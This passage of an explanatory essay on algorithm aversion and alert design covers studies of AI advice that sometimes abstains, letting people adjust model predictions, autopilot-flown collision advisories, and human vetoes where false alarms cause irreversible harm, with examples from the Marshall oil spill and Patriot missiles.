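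| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| **People who rated their financial skills highly** | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| **Everyone else** | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The drop among less confident people could be due to chance. But they outnumbered the others by about three to one, so acceptance across all participants hardly changed.

Among the self-rated experts, the benefit came mostly from preventing a decline in their acceptance of advice. On questions they had first answered wrongly, the two groups accepted advice at similar rates before the first abstention. Afterwards, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% in the group that always received advice, but not in the group whose AI sometimes abstained. The self-rated experts in that group also reported less mental effort. Wolczynski and colleagues regard this lower effort as the mechanism, but in their analysis it accounts for only about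 2 of the 15 percentage points.

Because all of the AI's advice was good, the experiment can't show whether abstention also makes people more willing to accept wrong advice.

When a detector abstains, operators may take that to mean that nothing is wrong. A pipeline operator's screen would have to distinguish "no leak detected" from "no reliable reading", and somebody would have to watch the pipeline more closely after the second message.

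Abstention can also suppress correct alerts. If Enbridge had set its leak software to abstain whenever it showed column separation, the software would have hidden the correct alarm at Marshall.

### Letting people adjust the output

Some people reject an algorithm because using it means giving up control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether a little control would make people more willing to use one. Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. They learned that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then chose between using the model and relying entirely on their own judgement.

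In the first study, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they could not change its predictions, and 76% chose it when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. In the second study, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its predictions, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles and 68% when the limit was 2. In both studies, people who could adjust the predictions also made smaller errors on average, because more of them used the model.

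Bohlen and colleagues found the same pattern in the bicycle experiment. The share of participants who chose the model was 51.1% when they could not change its predictions and 73.9% when they could adjust each one by up to 50 bicycles.

Being able to adjust predictions also makes people more willing to rely on another person. In another experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, the option to adjust raised the share choosing the model's predictions from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another person's from 21% to 41%. Adjustment may therefore work by satisfying a general wish for control, without changing how people feel about algorithms.

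Letting people adjust a model's predictions may still improve their opinion of it. In a third study, some participants could adjust the model's predictions in the first round, while others had to use them unchanged. In the next round, 30% of the first group chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12% of the second. Only the first group had learned how accurate their own predictions were, which may explain part of the gap.

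People often make the model's predictions worse when they change them. In the second round of that study, those who could adjust by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, compared with 20.3 for those who could adjust without limit and 24.5 for those who ignored the model. Participants had picked their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, limiting adjustments seems to keep most of the appeal of being able to make them, while preventing large mistakes. But it also prevents large corrections when a person has important information that the model lacks.

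Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found a clearer conflict between use and accuracy. They had 292 people choose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. Letting people monitor and adjust the recommendations raised the share choosing the algorithm by 7 percentage points, but decisions became less accurate. People were less likely to intervene when the algorithm's recommendations were furthest from the truth. Sele and Chugunova expect the trade-off to depend on the algorithm's reliability, the person's expertise, and whether the person can examine the information behind the recommendation.

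This is hard to apply directly to a detector, because an operator can't adjust an alert by two percentiles. Operators might instead choose between a full shutdown and a reduced flow, or change the alert threshold within limits. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* reports that people's aversion fell more when they could change an algorithm's output than when they could influence its design. If the same holds for detectors, letting operators choose the response may reduce aversion more than letting them help set up the software.

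### Letting the machine act first

With an ordinary alert, nothing happens until the operator responds. Engineers can instead design the system to act on its own and let the operator stop it. Hesitation then no longer delays the response, and an operator who doubts the alert has to intervene to prevent the response.

When TCAS tells the crew of an Airbus A380 or A350 to climb or descend, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre, although the pilots can disconnect it and take over. According to 50 Sky Shades' *Risks from In-flight Pilot Error Persist* (2015), Airbus introduced the system partly because it was concerned that pilots would respond too slowly or incorrectly. The article cites EUROCONTROL figures for about 800 incidents in European airspace in 2014. About 8% of crews did the opposite of what TCAS instructed, and another 17% climbed or descended too slowly or too quickly. When TCAS issued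 a follow-up advisory, 36% of responses were improper.

An autopilot that flew each advisory accurately would prevent the weak, missing and excessive responses that Michalski and Drozdowski found on radar, provided the crew left it on. It could also respond sooner. In the earlier climb example, starting at once instead of after five seconds would raise the height gained from about 460 feet to about 590.

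It would do less about crews who deliberately reject an advisory, for example because they can see the other aircraft. These crews could also disconnect the autopilot, but that takes a deliberate step that some might not take.

Apparently, neither Airbus nor EUROCONTROL had published compliance rates for the automatic system by early December 2026, so its actual benefit is unknown. A fair test would use the same radar measure to compare aircraft with and without the system on similar routes. It would also record how often crews disconnected the autopilot and whether they were right to.

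The autopilot will also fly false advisories, but these usually do little harm. A more serious worry is that pilots who seldom fly advisories by hand may do worse when the autopilot is off. Some safety experts quoted by 50 Sky Shades already blamed complacency and too much reliance on automation for poor responses to advisories.

Letting people veto an automatic system's actions does not guarantee that they will stop the wrong ones. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants with support from what they believed was an AI, and incorrect support affected their judgements. Supervisors of an automatic system could be misled in the same way, so they need independent evidence and enough time to use it.

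### When a false alarm does permanent harm

Acting first is unsuitable when a false alarm does serious harm that nobody can undo. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is correct, *F* the loss from acting on a false one, and *q* the share of false alerts that a person stops before the harm is done. The average loss per alert from false alarms is then:

(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*F*

For a collision advisory, *F* is small, so even a *q* of zero may be acceptable. For a missile system, *F* is very large because a missile can destroy an airliner, and it can do so within seconds of launch, which leaves little chance to stop a mistake. Even if 99% of such a system's alerts were correct, automatic firing with no effective veto would hit the wrong target about ten times in every 1,000 alerts. Requiring human approval leaves a chance to catch the error, but it does not remove the danger. In 2003, Patriot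 operators approved firing on wrongly identified targets.

Sometimes the machine can take a reversible step and leave the rest to a person. Security software can quarantine a suspicious file, which staff can restore if the alarm was false. Automatic deletion, which Target had switched off, could permanently destroy legitimate files. Even quarantine can interrupt a business if the file is essential.

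Most of the oil at Marshall escaped during the two restarts, so a lock on restarting the pipeline would have prevented most of the spill. The lock would have kept the pumps off after such an alarm until someone ruled out a leak with evidence from outside the software, such as an inspection of the line. Because the pipeline had already stopped as planned, a false alarm would only have prolonged the stop.

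Such a lock would often make operators wait for an inspection before they could pump again, because leak alarms were fairly common when a line was starting or stopping. If a supervisor could release the lock by declaring column separation, staff might release it out of habit, just as Enbridge's staff dismissed the alarms.
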